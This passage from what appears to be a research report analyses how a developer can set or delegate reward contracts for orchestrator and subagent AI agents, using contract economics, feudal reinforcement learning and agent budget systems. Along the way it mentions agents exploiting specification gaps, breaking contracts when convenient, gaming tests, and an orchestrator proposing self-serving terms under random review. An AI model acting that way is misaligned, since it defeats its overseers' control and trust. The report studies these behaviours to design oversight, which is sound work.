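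Their survey of the economics nevertheless offers some support for letting the orchestrator set the contracts. It reports that authority over whatever a contract leaves open should go to the party whose unspecified decisions most affect the joint result. In the invoice example that may well be the orchestrator, since a bad split of the task can spoil everyone's work. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, subordinates put less effort into finding things out if an informed superior may overrule them, so a superior can gain by staying uninformed. (This runs against the finding in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* that an expert who has to persuade somebody may gather more useful information.) The survey also covers jobs with several aims, only some of them measurable. A school that pays teachers for test scores gets less creative teaching, so a weaker reward for scores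 can be better. An orchestrator that reads the test writer's tests could adjust rewards in this way for each job, for instance by lowering the reward per fault if many of the faults are trivial.

How well language models fill gaps in a contract depends on whose contract it is. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, finds them very good at reconstructing missing terms in contracts that humans wrote. It limits its recommendations to those contracts because the aim of legal interpretation is to establish what a human party meant. An orchestrator working out what the firm would have wanted is doing something similar. A contract between the orchestrator and a subagent is less similar, since there may be no human intention behind any particular term.

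Results are worse for contracts that agents write themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated and carried out contracts in ordinary language, and got less value from them than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. The agents also left out contingencies that plain language would have let them include, and broke their contracts when it suited them. An orchestrator's contracts would therefore also have gaps, though the orchestrator would be available to repair them.

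Gaps in a contract do more harm when agents work quickly. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, argues that agents, without any intent to deceive, find and exploit omissions in a specification by trying alternatives orders of magnitude faster than humans do. This is a reason to let the orchestrator correct a subordinate's contract rather than wait for an engineer to notice the gap. But the orchestrator can also exploit whatever the firm left out of its own contract.

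### Managers that reward obedience

Machine learning had managers that reward their subordinates long before it had language-model agents. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton trained a hierarchy of managers to find a goal in a 32-by-32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and gave each region a manager. A manager could order the one below it to move to the next region north, south, east or west, or to search the current region, but only the lowest level moved through the maze.

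The hierarchy followed two principles, information hiding and reward hiding. Information hiding meant that each manager had only as much information about the maze as its own decisions required, and no sub-manager was told what its manager had been ordered to do. Reward hiding meant that a manager rewarded a sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not this served the manager's own superior. A sub-manager ordered to go south was rewarded for going south even if the goal lay to the east, and got nothing if it went east and found the goal.

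Reward hiding helps the lower levels learn before anyone has reached the goal. A sub-manager rewarded only when the whole team succeeds may wait a very long time, and it gets no reward for a good move if its manager sent it the wrong way. Kimi Team likewise judged the agents' final answer to be poor evidence of each subagent's work. The managers also benefited, because they learned only from attempts in which the lower levels had obeyed and so found out what their orders led to.

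The feudal system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first because it wasted moves on impossible or misplaced orders. It then became much faster, and a similar pattern followed when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. In tests on mazes of different sizes, its advantage appeared sooner as the task became more complex. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method and advise caution in interpreting the results. They also warn that the method can be very inefficient, since each sub-manager must learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones.

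The same feature that makes the scheme good for learning also worries a developer. If the orchestrator wants tests that pass, a test writer trained on reward hiding is rewarded for writing them and gets nothing for exposing the wrong totals that the firm cares about. In the maze, the top of the hierarchy was rewarded for reaching the goal itself and had hundreds of attempts in which to correct bad orders, whereas the firm delivers the invoice feature only once. Wu and colleagues' marking guide takes the opposite approach.

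Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger using the "zone of indifference", a term from organisation theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Current models comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top of a chain of agents can pass quickly to the bottom unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human to check it, but reward hiding gives a subagent no reason to do either.

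### Feudal methods since 1992

Later systems kept the managers and relaxed the rule. The best known is FeUdal Networks (2017), which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, places among methods that learn from rewards in the environment. Its manager earns the environment's reward and gives the worker a direction in which to change the network's representation of the agent's situation. The worker's reward measures how closely recent changes matched that direction, from 1 for a perfect match, through 0 for a change at right angles, to −1 for the opposite direction. According to *HERAKLES* (2025), which rebuilt the system for comparison, the worker maximises a weighted sum of this reward and the environment's, so it still gains something from reaching the goal even if it goes against the manager's direction.

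Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies For Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to one manager with several workers acting at the same time, which is closer to an orchestrator with subagents. The workers earn rewards for reaching the manager's subgoals, and only the manager is trained on the environment's reward. *SCOPE* (2025) trains a manager and an employee for text-based environments, and its training favours managers that reach the final goal with fewer subgoals. *HiPER* (2026) puts both roles in one language model, which decides whether to change its subgoal, names the subgoal and then acts. Each decision has its own learning signal. For teams of language-model agents, Zhang still finds few methods that give the orchestrator explicit credit for its own decisions, and none among those surveyed that trains it to decide when to stop.

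In the maze and in FeUdal Networks, people wrote the formula that rewarded workers for obedience, and the manager chose only which orders to give. This work is good evidence that a manager can usefully choose what its workers are rewarded for, but much weaker evidence for letting an orchestrator choose the size of the reward, which is the decision that matters most in the economic models.

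## The case for letting the orchestrator set terms within limits the developer fixes

Before the job starts, the developer can fix the set of contracts that the orchestrator may offer to subagents. During the job, the orchestrator picks from that set, using what it has learned about the code and the subtasks. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) works out what a principal, here the developer, can achieve this way.

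### Choosing which offers to allow

In this model, the developer publishes a list of permitted menus. A menu is a set of contracts, such as "ten tests for 2 dollars, or twenty tests for 5 dollars". The orchestrator has private information about the job and offers the subagent one menu from the list. The subagent has private information about its own costs and either picks one contract from the menu or refuses. The developer never communicates with the subagent.

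By Theorem 1, the developer can use a list of menus to get exactly those results that meet two conditions. The orchestrator must be willing to take part and report truthfully on average, without knowing the subagent's information. The subagent must be willing to do so even when it knows what the orchestrator knows, because the choice of menu can reveal it. If the developer dealt with both agents directly, the subagent would also only need to be willing on average, without knowing the orchestrator's information.

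Suppose a set of tests costs the test writer 1 dollar, and only the orchestrator knows whether the job is urgent. A firm that contracts directly could promise 1.50 dollars for urgent jobs and 0.70 for others, without saying which kind this one is. If both kinds are equally likely, the test writer expects 1.10 dollars and accepts. If the orchestrator makes the offers, the test writer can infer from a price of 0.70 that the job isn't urgent and will refuse, so every offer has to be acceptable on its own. If the developer runs the subagent and it cannot refuse, only the condition about truthful reports still applies.

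### A ceiling on prices

The model's first application is procurement. The orchestrator buys work from a subagent with the firm's money and values each unit of work at b. The firm values it at v(b), which is never more than b, perhaps because the orchestrator ignores what else the money could do. If the subagent delivers a quantity q for a price t, the payoffs are:

- firm: v(b)·q − t
- orchestrator: b·q − t
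- subagent: t − its cost

The orchestrator receives no payment of its own, so it is more like a present-day orchestrator with a token budget than one that keeps whatever it saves.

Thereze and Vaidya prove that the firm's best policy is a single cutoff if the gap between b and v(b) never narrows as b rises and the distribution of b meets a standard condition. An orchestrator offers whichever menu it likes best if its b is below the cutoff, and the menu it would have chosen at the cutoff if its b is above. The firm and the orchestrator both want any given amount of work done as cheaply as possible, and they disagree only about how much to buy. The firm therefore needs to limit only the scale of a menu and can leave the details to the orchestrator.

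In a simple example, an outside test writer's cost for a set of tests is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The tests' value to the orchestrator, b, follows the same distribution, and their value to the firm is 0.75b. Without a limit, the orchestrator offers b/2, which balances the chance that the test writer accepts against the price. The best ceiling for the firm is $0.30, which lowers the offer only when b is above $0.60.

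| Who sets the price | Price offered (dollars) | Firm's average gain |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Firm, one price for every job | 0.19 | 3.5 cents |
| Orchestrator, no limit | b/2 | 4.2 cents |
| Orchestrator, ceiling of 0.30 | b/2, but at most 0.30 | 4.5 cents |
| Firm, if it knew b | 0.375·b | 4.7 cents |

If the tests are worth only half of b to the firm, an orchestrator with no limit leaves the firm with nothing on average. One fixed price earns the firm 1.6 cents, and a ceiling of 17 cents earns it 1.9 cents. The ceiling beats both simpler arrangements whether the disagreement is mild or serious, but the firm has to know roughly how serious it is to choose the right ceiling.

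When the amount of work can vary, the firm can cap expected spending, or it can publish a maximum price for each quantity and let the orchestrator build any menu within those prices. Maximum prices are easier to enforce, because a program only has to compare each signed contract with a table. But the orchestrator can still get more work than the firm wants by leaving options off the menu. Suppose the firm has set maximum prices for 10, 20 and 40 tests, and the orchestrator leaves out the option of 20. Subagents with low costs that would have chosen 20 move up to 40, and those with higher costs move down to 10. If enough of them have low costs, the orchestrator gets more tests than the firm wanted to buy. Thereze and Vaidya show that the orchestrator doesn't gain from leaving out options when higher costs are more common than lower ones, and in that case maximum prices work as well as controlling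 whole menus.

The result supports a ceiling but not a floor. If the firm allowed shares between 0.3 and 0.6, as in the earlier example, the result would support only the upper limit. An orchestrator that keeps whatever it saves tends to offer too little, and a ceiling doesn't prevent that. The subagent in this application hides its cost rather than its effort, so the result is about prices and applies to shares only by analogy.

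### Computing time that somebody already owns

The second application is about who should get a scarce resource. Suppose the orchestrator and an outside company's subagent could both use the same reserved block of computing time. The firm wants the block to go to whichever agent values it more, with payments only between the two.

If the firm owns the block, it can achieve this with a list of paired prices. The orchestrator states its own value, λ, which sets the price at which the subagent can buy the block and the payment it can take for giving up its claim. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, the price is λ²/2 and the payment is λ − λ²/2. An orchestrator with a value of $0.60 lets the subagent buy the block for $0.18 or leave with $0.42. The subagent does better by buying exactly when its value is above $0.60, so the block goes to whichever agent values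 it more. The orchestrator nets $0.18 either way and could not do better on average by misstating its value.

Now suppose the orchestrator already owns half the block. It can keep that half, which is worth 0.30 to it, so it won't accept 0.18. Thereze and Vaidya prove that delegation cannot guarantee the right allocation if the orchestrator owns any share. If the orchestrator owns none, delegation can still work when the subagent owns some of the block, but in this example no more than half. So if the two agents own the whole block between them, delegation fails however they divide it. A firm that ran the exchange itself could succeed if neither agent owned more than three quarters and their values followed the same distribution. It could keep each agent uncertain about what the other had reported, which an orchestrator's open offer cannot do.

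This is a reason for the developer to keep ownership of computing budgets until the orchestrator assigns them to particular subtasks. Ye and Tan's system fits this advice because it keeps unspent budgets in a common pool.

### The same chain without limits

*Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a principal that sets no limits on how an intermediary chooses and pays a worker. The principal offers the intermediary a payment that depends on the result, and never sees the method the intermediary designs. The paper's motivating cases are freelance platforms, but the model also fits a developer who sees only the finished feature.

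In the main example, a task succeeds half the time and is worth 4 dollars when it does, so it is worth 2 dollars on average. Each of two workers has a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar. A developer who deals with them directly gives the task to the cheaper worker and pays it the other worker's cost, which averages 0.67 dollars, so the developer keeps 1.33 dollars on average.

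If it instead gives an intermediary a share α of the reward, the intermediary pays no worker more than α dollars. The developer then keeps

2(1 − α)·(1 − (1 − α)²)

The first part is the developer's portion of a completed task, and the second is the chance that at least one worker costs less than α. The best share is about 0.42, and the developer keeps 0.77, or 42% less than before. In a third of cases both workers cost more than 0.42, so nobody does the task, although it was worth doing.

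Bai and colleagues prove that, under a common condition on the distribution of costs, the developer keeps at least about a third of what it would earn directly. The loss shrinks toward zero as the number of workers grows. In the example, it would fall to about 21% with ten workers and 5% with a hundred. This decline requires the workers' costs to be independent of one another, so a hundred copies of one model would not bring the same benefit.

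The developer incurs this loss because it can't see or restrict what the intermediary does. If it could permit only the auction it would have run itself, it would again keep 1.33, less whatever the intermediary needs to cover its own costs. Thereze and Vaidya work through a related case, in which an intermediary can use an item or resell it. Suppose the firm sells the block of computing time to the orchestrator, which can resell it to the subagent, and their values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar. With no limits on resale, the firm earns 0.30 on average. An orchestrator that values the block at 0.60 offers it to the subagent for 0.80, and one that values it below 0.33 doesn't buy it.

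The firm can add both a discount for agreeing to a set resale price and a refund of 0.50 if the block goes unsold. The orchestrator with a value of 0.60 now resells at 0.60, and orchestrators with low values are willing to buy. The firm earns 0.42, as much as in the best auction it could run itself.

The two models therefore differ on when delegation causes a loss. In Bai and colleagues' model, it does unless many independent workers compete. In Thereze and Vaidya's model, the right limits can eliminate the loss in some settings, but not when the orchestrator already owns part of what the firm wants to allocate. Their prediction holds only if the developer can see every menu and there are no side contracts, and they leave open the question of collusion between the delegate and the agent.

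### Limits in proposed agent systems

Engineers have also proposed limits, mostly on what agents can use rather than what they can earn. Ye and Tan's contracts list the tools that an agent may call, so an agent assigned to analyse data cannot make payments even if it can reach the payment system. The contracts also set separate caps on tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money, and subcontracts must fit within the orchestrator's own cap on each. The orchestrator normally holds back 10–15% as a reserve. Within those limits, it decides each worker's task, budget and success criteria.

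Ye and Tan cap actual spending on each job. The procurement model has a similar cap, but it applies to expected spending, so a job that turns out to be expensive can still go ahead.

Ye and Tan ran four trials:

| Tasks | Limits | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 70 coding problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, compared with no token limit and 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 37 problems solved instead of 42 |
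| 50 research topics | Three agents sharing up to 100,000 tokens; 6 web searches for the researcher | No allocation above the total |
| 50 logic puzzles | 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning allowed at each step | 70%, 76% and 86% correct |
| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality |

The difference between 37 and 42 problems is small enough to be due to chance. The agents under contract used only about 3,500 tokens on average, far below the cap of 50,000, so the limit on rounds and the budget reminders in their instructions probably limited their use more than the cap did. In the research trial, software checked each allocation before the work started. The absence of violations shows that the software worked, but it is little evidence that the orchestrator divided the budget well. None of the trials let an orchestrator choose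 a reward within a range.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a longer list of limits and test none of them:

- **Narrowing permissions.** An agent that passes on a task can pass on only the access which that task needs, such as permission to read one folder. Digital tokens would enforce this, and each agent in a chain could add restrictions.
- **Permissions about permissions.** A separate rule states which kinds of access an agent may grant to others. An agent may be competent to use a tool but a poor judge of who else should have it.
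- **Revocation.** If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels its access along the whole chain.
- **Liability stops.** At set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask a human for new authority.
- **Checkable tasks only.** An agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. Otherwise it must split the task further.

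Of these, permissions about permissions come closest to Thereze and Vaidya's list of menus. A developer could extend them to rewards by stating which measures and shares the orchestrator may offer. The liability stops are harder to apply because an orchestrator that owns nothing cannot pay for the damage. In practice, it would have to stop and ask.

### How Claude treats an orchestrator

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives an example of authority within limits. It ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should follow. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators (the companies and people that build products on Claude) can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows.

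When one Claude directs others, it is "acting as an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents". What the subagents send back counts as information for the orchestrator, not instructions. Claude should treat an operator like a manager it trusts fairly well but not unconditionally, so a subagent would follow an orchestrator's reasonable instructions without needing a reason and refuse seriously unethical ones.

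The passage is about instructions and does not mention rewards. If the firm that deploys the system tells the orchestrator never to open customer records, the passage also does not explain how this rule reaches the test writer, which takes its instructions from the orchestrator. The firm would have to write the rule into the test writer's own definition or block access to the records. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on systems with several agents, and it warns that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

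### Approving proposals without reading them

Instead of fixing limits in advance, a developer could require the orchestrator to submit every contract for approval. The developer would then have a veto, but may not have control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide and includes the right to veto, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information.

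Aghion and Tirole list several things that increase a subordinate's real authority even when the superior keeps the formal right to decide, including an overloaded superior, lenient rules and urgent decisions. An engineer who has to approve contracts for 300 subagents while they wait is overloaded and short of time. Tomašev and colleagues expect people in this position to start approving requests by habit. They also warn that a firm may keep a person in the chain only to take the blame.

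A developer that approves every proposal unread keeps its formal authority, since it can start reading at any time, but it has no real authority over the terms it approves. It does have real authority over any limits that software applies, because a ceiling of 0.30 dollars blocks an offer of 0.40 dollars whether or not anyone reads the offer. The main advantage of limits over approvals is that the developer can set them with information about the typical job and none about the particular job.

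The developer could regain some control by having an engineer read a few proposals at random. Suppose the orchestrator earns 1 dollar per subtask and could earn another 10 cents by proposing terms that favor itself, but earns nothing if the engineer reads the proposal and sees the problem. If the engineer reads one proposal in eleven, self-serving terms earn the orchestrator an average of 1.10 × 10/11 = 1.00 dollar, no more than honest terms would. At a minute per proposal, checking 300 contracts at this rate takes under half an hour, while reading them all would take five hours. This works only if the orchestrator doesn't know which proposals the engineer will read and responds to the risk of being caught.

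The engineer must also be able to recognise a bad proposal. A high reward for finding currency faults looks wasteful to someone who hasn't seen how the server code converts currencies. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine decisions through and requiring a justification or a manual check when uncertainty is high. For the invoice job, the orchestrator could attach the relevant lines of code to any offer near the ceiling, so the engineer has the same evidence as the orchestrator when deciding whether to approve it.

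## How much is lost when the orchestrator sets the terms

The three cases below add an orchestrator to the single-agent benchmark, in which the subagent's effort is hidden but its costs are not. The calculations are this report's own, and published models of contracts through intermediaries serve as checks on them. Cases 1 and 2 assume the developer knows what the agents can do. In case 3, the developer isn't sure which subagent can do the job.

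### Case 1: an orchestrator that owns nothing

Suppose the invoice feature is worth 1 dollar to the firm if it works and nothing if it fails. One subagent writes the feature with effort e, between 0 and 1. The chance of success equals e, so average output is also e, and the effort costs the subagent e²/2. Nobody is averse to risk, and nobody can end up with less than zero.

For an AI agent, effort can mean spending. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the agent chooses a model and a number of tokens, and each extra token improves the output by less than the last. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats a provider's choice between cheap and expensive models the same way, and also rules out negative payments.

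If the firm offers the subagent a share b directly, the subagent chooses e = b. The firm keeps (1 − b)·b. This is largest at b = 1/2, where the firm earns 1/4.

Now suppose the firm promises the orchestrator a share α and lets it set the subagent's share. The orchestrator keeps (α − b)·b, so it passes on half of what it receives, b = α/2. The firm is left with

(1 − α)·α/2

This is largest at α = 1/2, where the firm earns 1/8.

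| | Firm sets the share | Orchestrator sets the share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Subagent's share, and chance of success | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Firm earns | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Orchestrator earns | 0 | 1/16 |
| Subagent earns | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Total | 3/8 | 7/32 |

The firm loses half its profit, and the orchestrator gains only half of what the firm loses. The subagent is worse off too, because it does less work for a smaller share.

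Economists call this double marginalisation. Bai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler on firms that sell through other firms. Suppose a manufacturer makes an item for 2 dollars and customers buy 10 − p items at a price of p. If it sells directly, it charges 6 dollars, sells four items and earns 16. If it sells through a retailer, it charges the retailer 6 dollars, the retailer charges customers 8, and two items sell. The manufacturer earns 8 and the retailer 4, the same proportions as in the table. Each firm adds a margin without counting the profit the other loses when sales fall.

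Each additional layer that takes its own margin halves the firm's profit again. With three layers of subagents, the default limit in Claude Code, the orchestrator and the first two layers would each take a margin before the contract reached the bottom layer. The firm would earn 1/32, or about 3 cents.

With only one worker, Bai and colleagues' model gives the same answer. The developer in their example would keep 1 dollar by contracting directly and 50 cents through the intermediary. The algebra matches because a worker whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar accepts a price p with probability p, just as the subagent here responds to a share b with effort b. More competing workers reduce the loss, as in the earlier example. But Bai and colleagues show that without assumptions about how costs are distributed, the loss has no upper limit.

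The figure of one half also depends on effort rising smoothly with the share. In the earlier test-writer example, a share of one quarter was just enough to get ordinary care. If the firm gives the orchestrator exactly one quarter, the orchestrator has to pass all of it on to get any work done. The firm then earns 3, as much as it would by offering the subagent a share itself (assuming again that agents break ties in the firm's favour). If the firm can use any contract, not just a share, letting the orchestrator set the terms lowers its profit from 3.5 to 3, a loss of 14%. Real subagents may well respond in steps, since the agent in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* switches models when its share crosses a threshold.

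### An upfront fee

In case 1, the loss disappears if the orchestrator can pay in advance. The firm charges it 25 cents for the job and lets it keep the whole dollar if the feature works. Before the fee, the orchestrator now earns (1 − b)·b on average, the same as the firm earned when it dealt with the subagent directly, so it also chooses a share of 1/2. This earns it an average of 25 cents, just enough to cover the fee, and the firm again earns 25 cents.

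Even a small fee helps. If the orchestrator can afford only 1/16 of a dollar, the firm can leave α at 1/2, collect the fee and earn 3/16, which recovers half the loss.

Franchises work like this, with the shopkeeper paying a fixed fee and buying supplies at cost. The method also works for longer chains. Miller and Yang (2015), in *Optimal Dynamic Contracts for a Large-Scale Principal-Agent Hierarchy*, study a chain of players who each see only the output of the one directly below. The player at the top can treat everyone below as a single agent and design one contract that gets the whole chain to follow its plan. However, the players are indifferent to risk in their pay, and payments can be negative, so limited liability does not restrict the contract.

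When the orchestrator sets the terms, the principal has to pay more. In *A theory of delegated contracting*, the principal specifies the output targets and payments that the intermediary must forward to the worker, but an intermediary with limited liability could still gain by changing them. The principal therefore has to pay the intermediary as much as it would gain from the change.

### What a fee could mean for an AI agent

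If the fee is 25 cents, the orchestrator loses that amount whenever the feature fails, which happens half the time. If another company supplies the orchestrator, that company can bear the loss. An orchestrator that the firm runs itself has no money to pay with, and no published agent system appears to charge its orchestrator a fee. Several substitutes for the fee are possible.

**A loan from the firm** doesn't work. If the firm gives the orchestrator 25 cents and takes it back as the fee, the firm only recovers its own money. It has also promised away the whole dollar, so it earns nothing, which is worse than the 1/8 of a dollar it would earn with no fee.

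An orchestrator that keeps its earnings between jobs could pay the fee from savings. Without a fee, it receives 25 cents each time a feature succeeds, which is enough to pay the full fee on the next job. But one failure would wipe out these savings, and the orchestrator could save nothing in a system like the one Ye and Tan built, where unspent budgets return to a common pool.

**Settling many jobs together** reduces the need for savings. Suppose the firm pays the subagents directly, credits the orchestrator with 50 cents per success, and after 100 jobs deducts a fee of 20 dollars and forgives any debt. The orchestrator needs 40 successes to cover the fee. If each job independently succeeds half the time, the orchestrator falls short about 2% of the time, and the firm earns almost 20 cents per job instead of 12.5. But the jobs may not be independent, since one flaw in a model could spoil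 all 100. And an orchestrator that is far behind near the end loses nothing by failing more jobs, because the firm will forgive its debt.

A training score can go below zero, so the people who write the scoring rule can charge a fee by subtracting a constant. Wu and colleagues' method already has a similar effect because it compares each attempt with the average of four. But awarding a score uses up none of the firm's resources, so the firm has no reason to be sparing with scores even without a fee. Double marginalisation is therefore mainly a problem for rewards that use up money or computing time.

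The firm may not need a fee if it can see what the subagent earns. Suppose the firm pays the subagent itself and gives the orchestrator 1% of what is left. The orchestrator then earns 0.01·(1 − b)·b, so it chooses b = 1/2, and the firm gets 99% of the 1/4 it would earn by setting the share itself. So the loss in case 1 comes from deducting the subagent's reward from the orchestrator's own, not from letting the orchestrator choose the share.

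Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, likewise find that enough monitoring and the right order of contracting can completely remove the incentive problems that delegation adds. Hofmann and Indjejikian (2023), in *Transparency in Hierarchies*, deliberately rule out tying a manager's reward to the contracts the manager signs. They argue that a principal who could do this would in effect have full authority over those contracts. A developer that logs every contract can do it, whereas an employer of human managers often can't.

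### Case 2: agents that dislike risk

Now suppose everyone can pay fees, but the orchestrator and the subagent are equally averse to risk. As in the benchmark, let r be their risk aversion, c the cost of effort and σ² the noise in measured output, and write x = r·c·σ². The fixed amounts again leave the firm with the whole surplus, which is average output minus the cost of effort and the burden of risk. If the firm deals with the subagent directly, the best share is 1/(1 + x) and the surplus is

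1/(2c(1 + x))

Under delegation, the firm gives the orchestrator a share β of output, and the orchestrator passes on b. The subagent's effort is b/c, and the orchestrator is left carrying the risk on β − b. It has to compensate the subagent for effort and risk, so it chooses b to make this as large as possible:

β·b/c − b²/(2c) − r·σ²·b²/2 − r·σ²·(β − b)²/2

The terms are the orchestrator's share of output, the subagent's cost of effort, the subagent's risk and the orchestrator's own risk. Setting the slope in b to zero and multiplying by c gives β − b − x·b + x·(β − b) = 0, so

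b = β(1 + x)/(1 + 2x)

The share that the orchestrator keeps, β − b, is then b·x/(1 + x). Substituting this into the surplus and choosing the best β gives

1/(2c(1 + x + x³/(1 + x)²))

The fraction lost by delegating works out at x³/((1 + x)³ + x³).

| x | Subagent's share, set by firm | Subagent's share, set by orchestrator | Orchestrator's share before paying subagent | Surplus lost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
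| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.908 | 0.991 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.857 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.176 | 0.308 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.099 | 43% |

The loss comes mostly from the orchestrator's risk. The orchestrator needs a stake in the output to have a reason to motivate the subagent, but that stake exposes it to luck. With x and c both equal to 1, delegation lowers the surplus from 0.250 to 0.222. About 0.025 of the difference comes from the orchestrator's risk, and only 0.003 from the subagent's smaller share.

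An orchestrator that is indifferent to risk would take the whole output, pay a fee and set the best share, so nothing would be lost. Training usually maximises an average score, so limited liability probably matters much more than risk for AI agents.

Hofmann and Indjejikian's formulas reduce exactly to those of case 2 if workers can't see one another's results and the manager and workers are equally averse to risk. Their example is a consulting firm in which a partner hires a senior consultant, who hires and pays the junior ones. They find that the partner typically invests more in measuring the juniors' work than she would if she contracted with them herself. This is consistent with the table, where halving the noise takes x from 1 to 0.5 and cuts the loss from 11% to 3.6%.

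Their model also includes a benefit of delegation that case 2 leaves out. When the manager sets the workers' contracts, it ties their pay partly to the results of its own work. This spreads its risk over the team, so the firm can give it stronger incentives. With three workers and every parameter equal to 1, Hofmann and Indjejikian's formulas imply that delegation loses the firm 0.064 on the workers' work and gains it 0.150 on the manager's. If the manager is half as productive, the gain is only 0.038, and the firm should set all the contracts. If the manager is moderately productive, it can be best for the manager to set some workers' contracts and the firm to set the rest. The benefit depends on workers having good informal evidence of the manager's effort before they sign, and it would disappear if the manager and workers didn't mind risk.

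Delegation can strengthen the subagents' incentives. Hubert (2020), in *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies*, reworks a model by Jaeyoung Sung in which the principal sees only a team's output minus the workers' pay. A manager with a stake in that net figure can make it steadier by giving the workers larger shares, because their pay then absorbs more of the random variation in output. The workers face stronger incentives than under direct contracting, but the principal earns less. Hubert finds that this loss shrinks if the manager reports output and pay separately, and that the hierarchy can do better than direct contracting if the manager makes the workers productive enough.

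Sung's model resembles the scheme in which the orchestrator gets 1% of what is left after the subagent is paid, so that scheme could also make shares too large. But the effect is negligible with such a small stake. At x = 1, the orchestrator would offer 0.5025 instead of 0.5.

### Case 3: an orchestrator that knows whom to choose

So far, the orchestrator has known no more than the firm. We now return to case 1, with no risk aversion and no fees, but assume that several subagents are available to write the feature and the firm can run only one. Only one of them is able to write it, and the others would produce nothing. The orchestrator knows from their earlier work which one is able, while the firm picks correctly with probability q.

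If the firm chooses the subagent and sets its share at 1/2, it earns 1/4 when it picks correctly and nothing otherwise. Its average earnings are therefore q/4, where q is the probability that it picks correctly. If it leaves everything to the orchestrator, the right subagent always does the work, but double marginalisation reduces the firm's earnings to 1/8. The firm therefore earns more by delegating when q is below 1/2. For example, a firm that guesses among four candidates earns 1/16 on average, half of what it would earn by delegating, while one that guesses between two does equally well either way.

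A third arrangement is better than both unless the firm is almost always right. The orchestrator chooses the subagent and receives a tiny share ε of the output, and the firm sets the subagent's share, b. The orchestrator earns nothing if it picks a subagent that can't do the job, so it picks the able one. The firm earns (1 − ε − b)·b, so it maximizes its earnings by setting b = (1 − ε)/2, which gives it (1 − ε)²/4.

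| Who chooses the subagent | Who sets its share | Firm earns |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Firm | Firm | q/4 |
| Orchestrator | Orchestrator | 0.125 |
| Orchestrator, for 1% of output | Firm | 0.245 |

Choosing who works and setting what they earn are separate powers, and a developer can delegate one without the other. In case 3, the orchestrator's useful knowledge is only about whom to choose, and the loss from full delegation comes entirely from its power to set the rate. The firm can therefore use what the orchestrator knows without accepting double marginalisation, although comparing only the first two rows suggests otherwise.

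A tiny share is enough only if choosing costs the orchestrator almost nothing. Suppose there are two candidates, and the orchestrator must spend 1 cent on a trial run to find out which one is able. The trial raises its chance of picking the able one from one half to one, so it needs a share of about 4% for the trial to be worthwhile. The firm then earns about 0.23, still far more than 0.125. A tiny share may also be too small if the orchestrator has another reason to prefer a particular subagent, such as saving its own tokens by choosing one it has already briefed.

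Many agent systems already partly separate the two powers. Kimi's orchestrator decides how to split up the work, while people decide what earns a reward. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a coding system with six standard types of subagent, including a coder, a tester and a reviewer. Each has a contract that limits its rounds of work, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs, and there are three preset budget levels. A developer could let an orchestrator choose among such types without letting it invent their terms. Ye and Tan suggest a wider choice, in which a program that routes tasks could configure a new agent to fit a particular contract instead of picking one from a fixed pool.

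Case 3 favors the developer in one respect, because the firm needs no local knowledge to set the right rate. If the subagent's cost were c·e²/2, the best share in case 1 would still be 1/2 for any c. In case 2, though, the best share depends on how noisy the measurement is, and the orchestrator may be the only one who knows that. Suppose c is 1 and x is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2, depending on the job. The best shares are then 0.80 and 0.33. A firm that had to use one share for both kinds of job would choose 0.47, and the average surplus would be 0.235 instead of 0.283, a loss of 17%. This loss is a reason to let the orchestrator influence the rate as well, preferably without deducting the subagent's reward from its own.

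The three cases also leave out the work an orchestrator saves the firm by gathering and processing information, such as reading thousands of lines of code before it picks a subagent. Mookherjee considers this saving perhaps the most important benefit of delegation. He points out that the theory deals mainly with the disadvantages of delegation, and that economists have made no progress in combining the effort of processing information with incentives.

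## Whether a fixed share of output is still the safest contract with an orchestrator in between

The calculations so far mostly assume that the developer knows what its subagents can do and what it costs them, but with AI agents it often doesn't. The test writer in the invoice example might find a shortcut that nobody at the firm has thought of, such as adapting tests from another project. A cautious developer can then judge a contract by its guarantee, the least the developer could earn under it, whatever the agents turn out to be able to do. For a single agent, no fixed contract has a better guarantee than a constant share of output. This usually remains true with an orchestrator in between, but the guarantee can be much smaller.

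### Why a share gives the best guarantee

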